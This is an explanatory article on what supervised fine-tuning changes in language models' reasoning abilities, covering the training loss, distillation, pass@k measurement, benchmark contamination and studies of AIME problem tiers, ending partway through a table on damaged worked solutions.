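# What supervised fine-tuning changes in a language model's abilities, and what it leaves out of reach

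## What is supervised fine-tuning, and how is a change in ability measured?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing language model further on example answers. Each example, or demonstration, pairs a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that answer more likely. Developers use SFT to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, to adapt a model to a field such as medicine and, since early 2025, to pass the extended reasoning of large models on to small ones. Researchers disagree about how far SFT can raise a model's abilities. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists studies in which fewer than a thousand well-chosen demonstrations greatly improved reasoning, and others in which SFT worsened performance on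 unfamiliar tasks.

### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining goes through a very large body of text and, at each position, raises the probability of the token that came next. This produces a model that continues documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has only been pretrained. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, faith-based social services and finally the calendar of 2009.

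SFT uses the same training rule as pretraining but on different text. Developers usually score the model's predictions only on the answer's tokens, not the prompt's, and they make smaller adjustments to the parameters. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate, which scales each adjustment, was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model rambles at the start of SFT, but after a few hundred steps it gives concise answers and stops where it should.

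The base model is the model before the fine-tuning being studied. Some base models have only been pretrained. Others are already instruction-tuned, meaning an earlier round of SFT taught them to respond to requests. When an instruction-tuned model improves, the gain is less likely to come from learning to answer requests.

For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the quantity that SFT minimises is

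L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the demonstration's earlier tokens. Suppose a worked solution continues with "therefore", to which the model gives probability 0.6. The loss on that token is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If the solution later continues with "wait", to which the model gives probability 0.01, the loss on that token is about 4.61.

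The second token also changes the model more. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the push on the demonstrated token's logit equals 1 − p, which is 0.40 for "therefore" and 0.99 for "wait", about two and a half times as much. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty therefore changes almost nothing. Every other token's logit goes down in proportion to its current probability.

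On familiar material, a model already gives most tokens a high probability. Li and colleagues measured the average probability that models gave to the tokens of their training sets before any SFT. It was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model specialised in mathematics, on mathematical solutions. The average was about 0.5 on medical reasoning and about 0.01 on puzzles built from figfont lettering, which uses text characters to draw large letters. Fine-tuning on mathematics therefore works mainly through the minority of tokens that the model considered unlikely, and the loss does not distinguish a missing step of reasoning from another author's choice of phrase.

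Li and colleagues tested what those tokens contribute. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on NuminaMath, a public collection of problems with solutions, and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The base model scored 20.2%, and ordinary SFT brought it to 22.7%. When they left out every token with a probability below 0.2, the score was 38.2%. But on the figfont puzzles, an objective that gave improbable tokens less weight did worse than the standard loss. So the heavy weight on improbable tokens probably hurts when the base model has already learned the subject and helps when it has learned nothing relevant.

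### Who writes the demonstrations

People wrote many of the early fine-tuning examples. Lambert recounts that soon after ChatGPT's release, the best available sets were human-written and had as few as 10,000 examples. Large sets of model-written text have since overtaken them on most tasks.

A model can also supply its own training examples. In a procedure called rejection sampling, the developer samples many answers from a model and trains on those that pass a check. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek used this procedure to build its reasoning model R1. A partly trained version generated candidate answers, and the selected ones, mixed with material unrelated to reasoning, made up about 800,000 examples for a further round of SFT. Text sampled from the model being trained is called on-policy data. Because the model produced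 this text, it consists of tokens to which the model already gives reasonable probability.

The third source is a teacher, usually a stronger model, whose answers the student learns to reproduce. This is called distillation, and most small open reasoning models were made this way. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain how it relates to SFT in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probabilities over all possible answers. That requires a sum over every answer, which is infeasible to compute, so practitioners use a single sampled answer instead, which gives exactly the SFT loss. Each sample therefore shows the student only one of the answers the teacher might have given.

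In reasoning work, the demonstration includes a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before the final answer. The chain can be short, like a textbook solution, or it can run to thousands of tokens and include exploration, checking and backtracking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows an early model working on the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, rearranges and reaches a fourth-degree polynomial. It then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and starts again from the original equation.

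That model did not learn to do so from demonstrations. DeepSeek started with a base model that had only been pretrained and used reinforcement learning (RL), which here means training on the model's own attempts. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded answers for having the correct final result and, separately, for following the required format. Training then raised the probability of answers that scored above their group's average and lowered the probability of the rest. Over the run, accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

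The two methods therefore train a model on different text. SFT can train it on a solution that it would almost never have written. RL of this kind trains only on the model's own attempts, and when all 16 earn the same reward, none is above the average and the model learns nothing from the question. However, RL rewards a correct answer no matter how the model reached it. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes this difference precise by rewriting SFT as a form of RL in which the reward is one for reproducing the demonstration exactly and zero for anything else, and each update is weighted by 1/p.

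Wu and colleagues argue that this weight causes excessively large updates. That claim seems too strong for a single token. At a probability of 0.01 the weight is 100, but a rare token's probability also changes very little when its logit changes. Multiplying the two effects gives the same 1 − p as before, which never exceeds one. Their remedy, multiplying each token's loss by its probability, still works well on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained this way on 100,000 NuminaMath examples, averaged 37.2% on the five benchmarks, against 23.6% after ordinary SFT.

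### One attempt and many

Researchers have to measure a model's ability by giving it new problems and marking the answers, because a low loss on the demonstrations shows only that the model imitates them well. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model with four billion parameters, on 50,000 mathematical answers written by a teacher model, and separately on 50,000 that the teacher had sampled more randomly. The model's loss stayed higher on the more varied set, yet training on that set led to a score 4.2 points higher on the 2025 AIME problems than training on the other.

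AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, supplies those problems in a large share of the studies. The Mathematical Association of America sets it for students who have done well in an earlier round. Each exam has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can easily mark it. There are two exams a year, with 30 questions in total, and a typical entrant gets four to six out of 15. Leading models have largely solved it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), a leaderboard on the 2024 and 2025 questions, with 98.1% in April 2026, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. AIME is still useful for studying small models, though they too have less room to improve. The final version of Yan and colleagues' four-billion-parameter student reached 88.5% on the 2024 questions.

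Most such scores are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Because models sample tokens at random, a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so researchers estimate pass@1 by averaging over several attempts. A second measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

Running k attempts and looking for a success gives a very noisy estimate of pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, sampled a larger number n instead, counted the c correct ones and calculated

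pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. Take 8 attempts of which 2 are correct, with k = 4. There are 70 ways to pick four attempts out of eight and 15 ways to pick four out of the six failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 2/8)⁴, gives 0.68, and on average it comes out too low.

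A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, so two models can have the same pass@1 but very different scores at larger k. For example, model A might always solve three problems out of ten and never solve the other seven, while model B has a 30% chance of solving each of the ten.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Model B | 30% | 76% | 99.7% |

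Real models lie in between. Chen and colleagues gave 164 programming problems to Codex, an early code model from OpenAI. It solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt and 70.2% within a hundred attempts. On three of the problems, a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even at 0.005, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 39%.

Pass@1 thus measures reliability, and pass@k at large k gives a rough estimate of reach. Training can move the two in opposite directions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@256 to estimate reach. Earlier studies had found that RL often raises pass@1 while pass@k at large k barely changes or even falls. Both measures are needed to tell whether training made existing ability reliable (elicitation) or added new ability (capability creation).

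Pass@k can mislead when k is large. AIME has only a thousand possible answers, so a program that guessed at random would score about 23% at pass@256. A high score is also useful in practice only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A later version of Codex produced a working program within a hundred samples for 77.5% of the problems, but when Chen and colleagues chose the sample with the highest average log-probability, it worked for 44.5%. More random sampling lowers pass@1 and raises pass@100, so a comparison that uses one randomness setting for both can also mislead.

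### New problems, and problems that only look new

Test problems that resemble the demonstrations show whether the model learned the task it was trained on. Out-of-distribution tests deliberately differ from the training examples, and they can do so in at least four ways. The rules may change. For example, a model trained on an arithmetic card game in which the king counts as ten may be tested on a version in which the king counts as thirteen. The domain may change, such as from mathematics to law or medicine. The problems may be of the same kind but longer, as when a model trained on sums of up to five digits is tested on twenty-digit sums. Or the test may combine familiar skills in a new way.

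Success on one of these implies little about the others, so papers that report a single out-of-distribution score are hard to compare. Yu and colleagues cite one study in which out-of-distribution performance fell early in SFT and later recovered, and another in which it rose first and then declined. They suggest that the results may differ because the studies used different tasks.

Small test sets make changes in ability hard to measure. On 30 questions, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed. They found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the worst instability on AIME 2024 and another small competition set. Many published gains from applying RL to one distilled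 model of 1.5 billion parameters fell within that spread. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Averaging reduces the variation from sampling, but the result still depends on which 30 questions the examiners chose, so a gap of two or three points on one year's AIME is weak evidence regardless of the number of runs.

Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, inflates scores without any gain in ability. It mostly happens by accident, when developers collect training data from public websites that host benchmarks. Lambert reports that the team behind the open model Tülu 3 searched popular fine-tuning sets for eight-token sequences that also appeared in test questions, and found questions from the MATH benchmark in NuminaMath. Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both trained on NuminaMath, and one of their five tests was a selection from MATH. Their comparisons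 between loss functions are more reliable than their absolute scores, since every version of the model saw the same data.

Leakage during pretraining is harder to establish. Some Qwen models, which much of this research uses, improved on mathematics benchmarks after RL with random rewards. Such rewards should teach nothing, so Lambert takes the improvement as a sign that the models had already been trained on very similar problems. One check is to change the numbers or wording of a known question, but a drop in accuracy does not prove a leak, because it may reflect training on a particular format. It is safer to use questions written after the model was released. The benchmark *AIME 2026* consists of the 30 problems set that year, so no model released in 2025 can have been trained on them.

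## Which problems does fine-tuning on worked solutions unlock?

In early 2025 two research groups found that about a thousand worked solutions were enough to make a mid-sized model solve half of the problems on AIME. Both groups trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on long chains of thought. Later work showed that the effect varied by problem. After training on a thousand worked solutions, the model solved about a third of the exam's problems almost every time. Much larger training sets slowly improved its results on another 40%, and a few problems remained almost impossible for it.

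### A thousand demonstrations

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, gathered 59,029 questions, most of them in mathematics, and had Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a solution to each. They discarded badly formatted questions and most of those that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already answer, then chose 1,000 of the rest across some 50 fields, favoring long solutions. Training on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%. A method the researchers call budget forcing added another 6.7 points without further training. When the model was about to end its reasoning, they blocked the ending and appended the word "Wait", up to four times in the best run, which could lead the model to recheck its work.

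In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used even fewer demonstrations. They started from tens of millions of problems, kept 817 that strong reasoning models often failed, and picked solutions with clear steps and frequent checks. Some solutions came from people and others from several models, including DeepSeek-R1. The trained model scored 57.1% on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, compared with 16.5% for the base model.

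Ye and colleagues concluded that when a model has learned the relevant knowledge in pretraining, a few well-made demonstrations of how to use it can be enough. To test the role of pretraining, they trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. This older model has the same size and architecture, but Alibaba pretrained it on poorer data, especially in mathematics and code. It reached only 10.0%. The result fits their hypothesis, but the two models also differ in their later training, so mathematical knowledge may account for only part of the gap.

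The two papers give different starting scores for the same base model, 26.7% and 16.5%. Muennighoff and colleagues took one answer per problem with random sampling switched off, so 26.7% means it solved 8 of the 30 problems. The score can still vary between runs. They saw pairs of runs produce thousands of identical tokens, then differ in a single token because of tiny numerical differences in the hardware's calculations, and end with different answers.

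### Sorting thirty problems by difficulty

A total score doesn't show which problems the training unlocked. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME one by one. They ran six models eight times on each problem. One was the base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Two had trained on about a thousand demonstrations: LIMO's model and s1.1, a version of s1 trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same 1,000 questions. The other three, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and STILL-3, had much heavier training, and STILL-3 can also run Python code while it reasons.

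The stronger models generally solved whatever the weaker ones solved, and more. Sun and colleagues used this pattern to sort the problems into four tiers:

- Easy: 4 problems that the base model solved in more than half of its attempts.
- Medium: 10 problems on which the models with about a thousand demonstrations passed 50%.
- Extremely Hard: 4 problems with accuracy below 10% "across all models".
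- Hard: the remaining 12.

The new runs also corrected some published scores. The original s1 model averaged 35.8%, far below its published 50.0%. LIMO's model (53.8%) and s1.1 (56.3%) came close to their published results. The base model averaged 14.6%.

Sun and colleagues then trained the base model themselves on demonstration sets of different sizes. They took the demonstrations from OpenR1-Math-220k, a public collection of R1's solutions to NuminaMath problems, and kept only solutions with a correct final answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent and includes OpenThinker2-32B, a public model trained from the same base on about a million demonstrations.

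| Model or number of demonstrations | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely Hard | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 59.6 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 |
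| OpenThinker2-32B (about 1 million) | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 78.1 | 9.4 | 78.8 |

The Medium tier changed most. The base model failed every attempt at half of the ten problems in this tier. After fine-tuning on 1,000 worked solutions, it succeeded in 93.4% of attempts across all ten. The branch of mathematics the solutions came from hardly mattered. When Sun and colleagues took all 1,000 from a single branch, such as algebra, calculus or geometry, the model still scored between 87.5% and 92.9% on the Medium problems, which come from several branches. However, the solutions had to be long, and R1's worked better than Gemini's.

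Part of this jump follows from the definition of the tier. Medium problems are those that LIMO's model and s1.1 usually solved, so similar models are likely to solve them too. But the definition does not guarantee that solutions from one branch would be enough, or that accuracy would be around 90% instead of 55%. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern on the 2025 AIME, where 1,000 demonstrations again brought the model close to a perfect score on the Medium problems. They had also sorted those problems by model scores, so this result, too, follows partly from how the tier was defined.

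If demonstrations from any branch are enough, the model is probably learning a general way of working through problems. To check this directly, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained models' solutions to Medium problems with R1's. It rated about half as almost identical in approach and the rest as mostly similar, whichever branch the training data came from.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because some problems have one natural approach. In the paper's example, the task is to find the smallest sphere that can contain any box with surface area 54 and volume 23. R1 and two of the trained models set two sides of the box equal, and the trained models then solved a³ − 27a + 46 = 0. The human solution printed in the paper also sets two sides equal and reaches the same equation, although the paper describes it as completely different.

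The gains were much smaller on problems that need specialised knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions, many at graduate level. On its mathematics questions with exact answers, the base model scored 5.6%, LIMO's model 7.6% and s1.1 5.2%. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that a small set of demonstrations works only where the model already has the relevant knowledge.

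### Why the Hard problems yield slowly

On the Hard tier, accuracy rose from 28.4% with 1,000 demonstrations to 52.1% with 10,000. OpenThinker2-32B reached 64.6% with about a million. Sun and colleagues describe the trend as logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in data adding a similar number of points until accuracy levels off at about 65%.

Their results are better evidence for slow growth than for that plateau. Models trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations scored 47.9%, 52.1% and 49.0%, and a public model trained on 114,000 scored 47.9%. Each score comes from 96 attempts (eight at each of twelve problems), so the best and worst of these four results differ by only four correct answers. OpenThinker2-32B, which was trained on the most data and a different mixture of it, scored about 15 points higher than most of them. The plateau at 65% is therefore based on one model, and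 only models trained on still more data could show whether scores level off there.

Sun and colleagues attribute the slow progress to the number of steps in a solution. Their main example is a geometry problem. A triangle ABC with AB = 5, BC = 9 and AC = 10 is inscribed in a circle. The tangents to the circle at B and C meet at D, and the line AD crosses the circle again at P. The task is to find the length AP.

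A model that uses coordinates can place B at (0, 0) and C at (9, 0). It then has to work out that

- A lies at (1/3, 4√14/3),
- the centre of the circle lies at (9/2, 33√14/56),
- D lies at (9/2, −27√14/11).

Finally, it must find where AD meets the circle again and calculate the distance, which is 100/13. An error in any step makes the answer wrong.

The researchers split the problem into four subquestions and gave each one to the models eight times. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of solving the whole problem is the product of the chances for the steps. For LIMO's model this is

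1.00 × 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.25 = 0.191

or 19.1%. The model actually solved the whole problem in one attempt out of eight, which is 12.5%. For s1.1 the product was 32.8% and the measured rate 37.5%. For QwQ-32B they were 87.5% and 75.0%. With only eight attempts behind each number, this is reasonable agreement.

The same calculation shows why improvement can be gradual. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time solves the whole problem 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it solves the problem 90% of the time. More demonstrations may make each step slightly more reliable, and these small gains add up over a long solution. In the LIMO example, though, most of the loss came from the last subquestion, which the model got right in only two of eight attempts, so a single weak skill can matter more than the number of steps.

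The rule fails on a second example, a problem about a tetrahedron whose opposite edges are equal, with lengths √41, √80 and √89. One point inside it is equally far from all four faces, and the task is to find that distance. LIMO's model failed the first subquestion, the volume, in all eight attempts, and always got the other two right. The product of the three success rates is zero, but the model solved the whole problem once.

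The subquestion called for a heavy calculation with a determinant, but there is an easier way. The tetrahedron fits inside a box with sides 4, 5 and 8, and its volume is a third of the box's, or 160/3. Whether or not the model found this shortcut, the product describes only one way to solve a problem, and it leaves out the possibility that a model notices and corrects a mistake.

### More examples, better examples or more passes

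Muennighoff and colleagues, like Ye and colleagues, attributed much of their results to careful selection of the training examples. In s1's comparison, a model trained on 1,000 random questions from the same pool scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, against 50.0% for one trained on the selected questions. Ye and colleagues trained LIMO's base model on the 114,000 demonstrations in OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection, and it scored 50.2%, against LIMO's 57.1%.

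Results from Sun and colleagues suggest the opposite. The model they fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations, drawn at random from several branches of mathematics, scored 55.7% on the whole exam, between the scores they measured for LIMO's model and s1.1. They also tested a public model trained on OpenThoughts-114k, which scored 64.2%, well above all three.

They also tried using the test questions to choose demonstrations, which gave selection an unfair advantage. For each Hard problem, they found the 90 most similar questions in the training collection, which gave about 1,000 demonstrations in total. This raised accuracy on the Hard tier from 28.4% to 33.6%, while doubling the size of the ordinary set raised it to 38.5%.

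Sun and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point because they averaged over repeated attempts and, for the closest comparisons, over four training runs. The s1 comparison used one answer per problem, and its 13-point difference amounts to four problems. In Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison, the model trained on the full 59,000 examples scored 3.3 points higher than the one trained on the selected 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −13.3 to +20.0 points.

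Selection still matters. Sun and colleagues drew their 1,000 "random" demonstrations from the longest solutions in their collection, and s1's selection also favoured length. When Sun and colleagues trained on a set chosen to be unlike the AIME problems, the model scored 49.6% on the whole exam, six points below the model trained on the ordinary set. The wrong kind of data can also do harm in any quantity. When Ye and colleagues trained the base model on 100,000 of NuminaMath's mostly short solutions, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%.

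Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) studied data selection on a larger scale in *OpenThoughts*, running more than 1,000 experiments. In most of them, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 demonstrations and varied one choice at a time. Questions from the one or two best sources worked better than a mixture of eight or sixteen. Sampling many answers to the same question was an effective way to enlarge the training set. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though it scored lower on the target benchmarks. None of the methods for filtering out bad answers helped significantly.

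Guha and colleagues combined the best choices in OpenThoughts3, a set of 1.2 million demonstrations. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 69.0% on the 2024 AIME and 53.3% on the 2025 AIME. Its predecessor, which had the same base model and about a million demonstrations, had scored 60.7% and 38.7%. The new set was only about a fifth larger, so the gain of nearly 15 points on the 2025 exam must come largely from the choice of questions and teacher. Overfitting to the test is unlikely to explain the gain, because they removed training questions that resembled test questions and did not look at 2025 AIME scores until their experiments were over.

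The size of the model being trained also matters. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Bespoke-Stratos-17K, a set of 17,000 demonstrations, scored 14.3% on the 2024 AIME (Guha et al.), while its 32-billion-parameter counterpart scored 63.3% (Muennighoff et al.). The scores come from different evaluations, but that alone could hardly explain a 49-point gap. The thousand-example results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct therefore may not hold for smaller models of the same generation.

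The amount of training usually varies with the number of demonstrations, which all of these comparisons treat as the only variable. Sun and colleagues went through each set five times in batches of 32, so the model received only about 16 updates with 100 demonstrations and more than 3,000 with 20,000.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fixed the number of updates at 51,200, with one demonstration per update, and varied how many times each demonstration was repeated. They started from models that had only been pretrained. After one pass through 51,200 different demonstrations, Olmo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 17.7% on the 2024 AIME, with a pass@16 of 46.7%. After sixteen passes through 3,200 demonstrations, it scored 42.3%, with a pass@16 of 80.0%. Two Qwen3 models also did much better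 with repetition, even though the researchers had chosen each model's learning rate to suit a single pass.

Much of the difference probably came from whether the model finished its answers. After one pass, it finished only 24% of them within the 30,000-token limit, compared with 89% after 32 passes. A model that never stops reasoning gives no final answer, so its AIME score can stay low even when it could carry out many of the steps.

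Repeating the training set stopped helping once the model could predict almost every token in it, usually after 16 to 32 passes. Further passes could lower scores. Qwen3-4B did best after eight passes, averaging 29.1% over the two AIME exams and a set of graduate-level science questions. Its average had fallen to 12.4% after 128 passes.

More data still helped when the teacher was good enough. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 passes on mathematical solutions by Qwen3-8B. Going from 400 to 1,600 demonstrations raised its average score from 26.1% to 35.5%. With the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as teacher, the same increase raised the average only from 20.6% to 20.8%.

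In the tier study, Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs at least 500 demonstrations to master the Medium problems. After training on 100, their model did worse than the base model even on Easy problems. But the smallest sets also gave the model few updates, so too little training could explain that failure as well as too few examples could. Kopiczko and colleagues found that training on 400 demonstrations, repeated 128 times, beat a single pass through 51,200 by 12 to 26 points. They used different models and batch sizes, so the threshold of 500 may still hold for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but it has been shown for that model only with five passes through the data.

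### The four hardest problems

More data brought no visible progress on the Extremely Hard tier. Sun and colleagues write that all their models scored 0% there, but their results include scores of about 1% for several runs with 1,000 demonstrations. These problems were therefore not strictly impossible for the trained models, though a single success in 128 attempts is enough to give a score of 0.8%.

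R1 itself succeeded in only 3 of 32 attempts (9.4%). This makes the tier a poor test of SFT in general, because the researchers kept only R1's correct solutions, so their training data probably contained few problems of the kind that R1 usually fails. STILL-3, which had access to Python, reached 25%. The average over the six models fits the tier's definition, but STILL-3's score does not if every model has to stay below 10%.

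Sun and colleagues studied R1's failures on three of the four problems to find out what was missing. In one problem, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to where a red one was.

The simplest method is to count by the number of blue corners. With three or fewer, a suitable rotation always exists, which gives 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 = 93 colourings. With four, one exists for 22 colourings. With five or more, none exists because there are not enough red places. The probability is 115/256.

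R1 counted by rotation instead. Several rotations can work for the same colouring, so this method requires many corrections for double counting. R1 lost track of them, found only 10 valid colourings with four blue corners and answered 41/256. Advising it to choose a manageable method did not help, nor did explicitly warning it against the one it was using. It succeeded when the researchers told it to count by the arrangement of the blue corners. It also found the correct number of colourings with four blue corners, 22, when they asked about that case alone. R1 could therefore do the parts of this problem but did not choose the method that made them manageable.

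Another problem is to count how many times two zigzag curves cross, and the answer is 385. With some help, R1 got 384, which leaves out one special crossing, but then rejected that number as impossibly large. The third problem involves counting rectangles inside a twelve-sided figure, and even a hint that the answer was three times the sum of two simpler counts did not help.

Sun and colleagues suggest that reading and writing text one token at a time limits a model's geometric intuition. This conclusion seems too general to draw from one model's failures on a few problems, and newer language models solve nearly all of the exam's problems. Sun and colleagues also treat R1's ability as an upper bound for models that learn from its solutions. That may be roughly right, but a different teacher could demonstrate methods that R1 does not use.

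They also claim that a model with a small amount of SFT can solve as many AIME problems as R1 if it has enough attempts. Their models trained on 1,000 geometry solutions did solve 90% of the problems at least once, the same share as R1. But that result pools 32 attempts per problem, eight from each of four separately trained models, while R1 had eight. With eight attempts each, their models trained on 2,000 to 20,000 demonstrations solved between 77% and 83%, and LIMO's model came closest to R1 at about 87%.

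### Did the ceiling hold?

In January 2026 Yan and colleagues released DASD-4B-Thinking, the four-billion-parameter student mentioned earlier that scored 88.5% on the 2024 AIME. They trained it by SFT on 448,000 demonstrations, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the teacher. The score is averaged over 64 attempts per problem, so sampling noise is small.

The paper gives no scores for individual problems, but the model's 88.5% average implies that it sometimes solved problems in the top tier. A model that always solved the 26 problems outside that tier and never solved the other four would score 86.7%. An average of 88.5% corresponds to 26.55 of the 30 problems, so even if the model was perfect on the other 26, its average accuracy on the top four must have been at least 14%. If it missed 5% of its attempts on the Hard tier, its accuracy on the top tier would have to be about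 29%.

The model must also have passed the supposed 65% plateau on the Hard tier. Even if it solved all 18 problems in the other three tiers, the remaining 8.55 of its 26.55 solved problems must have come from the 12 Hard ones, a score of 71% on that tier.

These results do not depend much on the last stage of training, which used answers that the student began and the teacher finished. Before that stage, the model scored 87.7%, which implies at least 8% on the top tier and at least 69% on the Hard tier.

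OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which Nvidia distilled from a newer version of R1 with 30 million examples, gives some further support. Yan and colleagues list it at 84.7%, or 25.4 problems. To reach that score with only 65% on the Hard tier, it would have needed to solve the top four problems in 90% of attempts. So at least one of the two limits did not hold for this model either.

The number of demonstrations cannot explain DASD-4B-Thinking's success. It already scored 84.2% after its first stage of training, which used about 105,000 demonstrations. OpenThinker-32B, which has eight times as many parameters and was trained on 114,000 demonstrations, scored 64.2% in Sun and colleagues' runs.

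However, DASD-4B-Thinking started from a very different model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which is newer and which Alibaba had already trained well beyond pretraining. That model scored 47.4% on the 2025 AIME before Yan and colleagues fine-tuned it. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved only one of the exam's 30 problems more than half the time. Some of the ability behind DASD-4B-Thinking's final score was therefore probably there before SFT.

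The teacher was also stronger, and the student could reason at greater length. Yan and colleagues allowed up to 102,400 tokens per answer, about three times the limit Ye and colleagues set for LIMO. The longer limit could matter most on the problems in question, since Sun and colleagues saw R1 rush to a wrong answer after a long chain of thought on the octagon problem.

Some test questions may also have been in the training data. Some of the training questions came from NuminaMath and from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website that also hosts AIME problems and solutions. Yan and colleagues describe filters for overlong, malformed and repetitive answers, but no check for overlap with the test. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain all of the gains, because the model also scored 83.3% on the 2025 AIME and nearly doubled its score on recent programming problems, from 35.1% to 67.5%.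 Still, the minimum of 14% on the top tier amounts to about half a problem, so a single leaked question could produce it.

A cleaner test would keep the tier study's student model and change only the demonstrations. OpenThinker3-7B comes closest, since its base model is from the same Qwen2.5 generation, though it is smaller. It scores 69.0%, or 20.7 problems, which a model can reach without solving any of the top four. The evidence that SFT can take a model past the old ceiling therefore comes mainly from a newer student, and it is still unclear how much of the progress is due to the demonstrations.

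## What in a worked solution does the model learn from?

A worked solution contains facts and calculations, a final answer, an order of steps, and habits such as checking a result or backing out of a dead end. A model could learn from any of these during fine-tuning. To find out which ones matter, researchers damage one, keep the others as intact as they can, and measure how much of the usual gain from fine-tuning remains. Wrong answers and many wrong numbers reduce the gain surprisingly little, but most of it is lost when the steps no longer follow from one another.

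### Wrong answers and wrong numbers

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged worked solutions in several ways and tested the effect of training on them. They used one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned model from the thousand-example studies. They started with 4,618 correct long chains of thought from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column averages AIME 2024, OlympiadBench (a larger set of olympiad problems) and two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC 2023.

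| Training data | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.7 | 47.6 | 54.2 |
| Correct solutions | 40.0 | 58.5 | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 30.0 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0 | 54.8 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| No sentences with words like "wait" | 33.3 | 54.4 | 63.0 |
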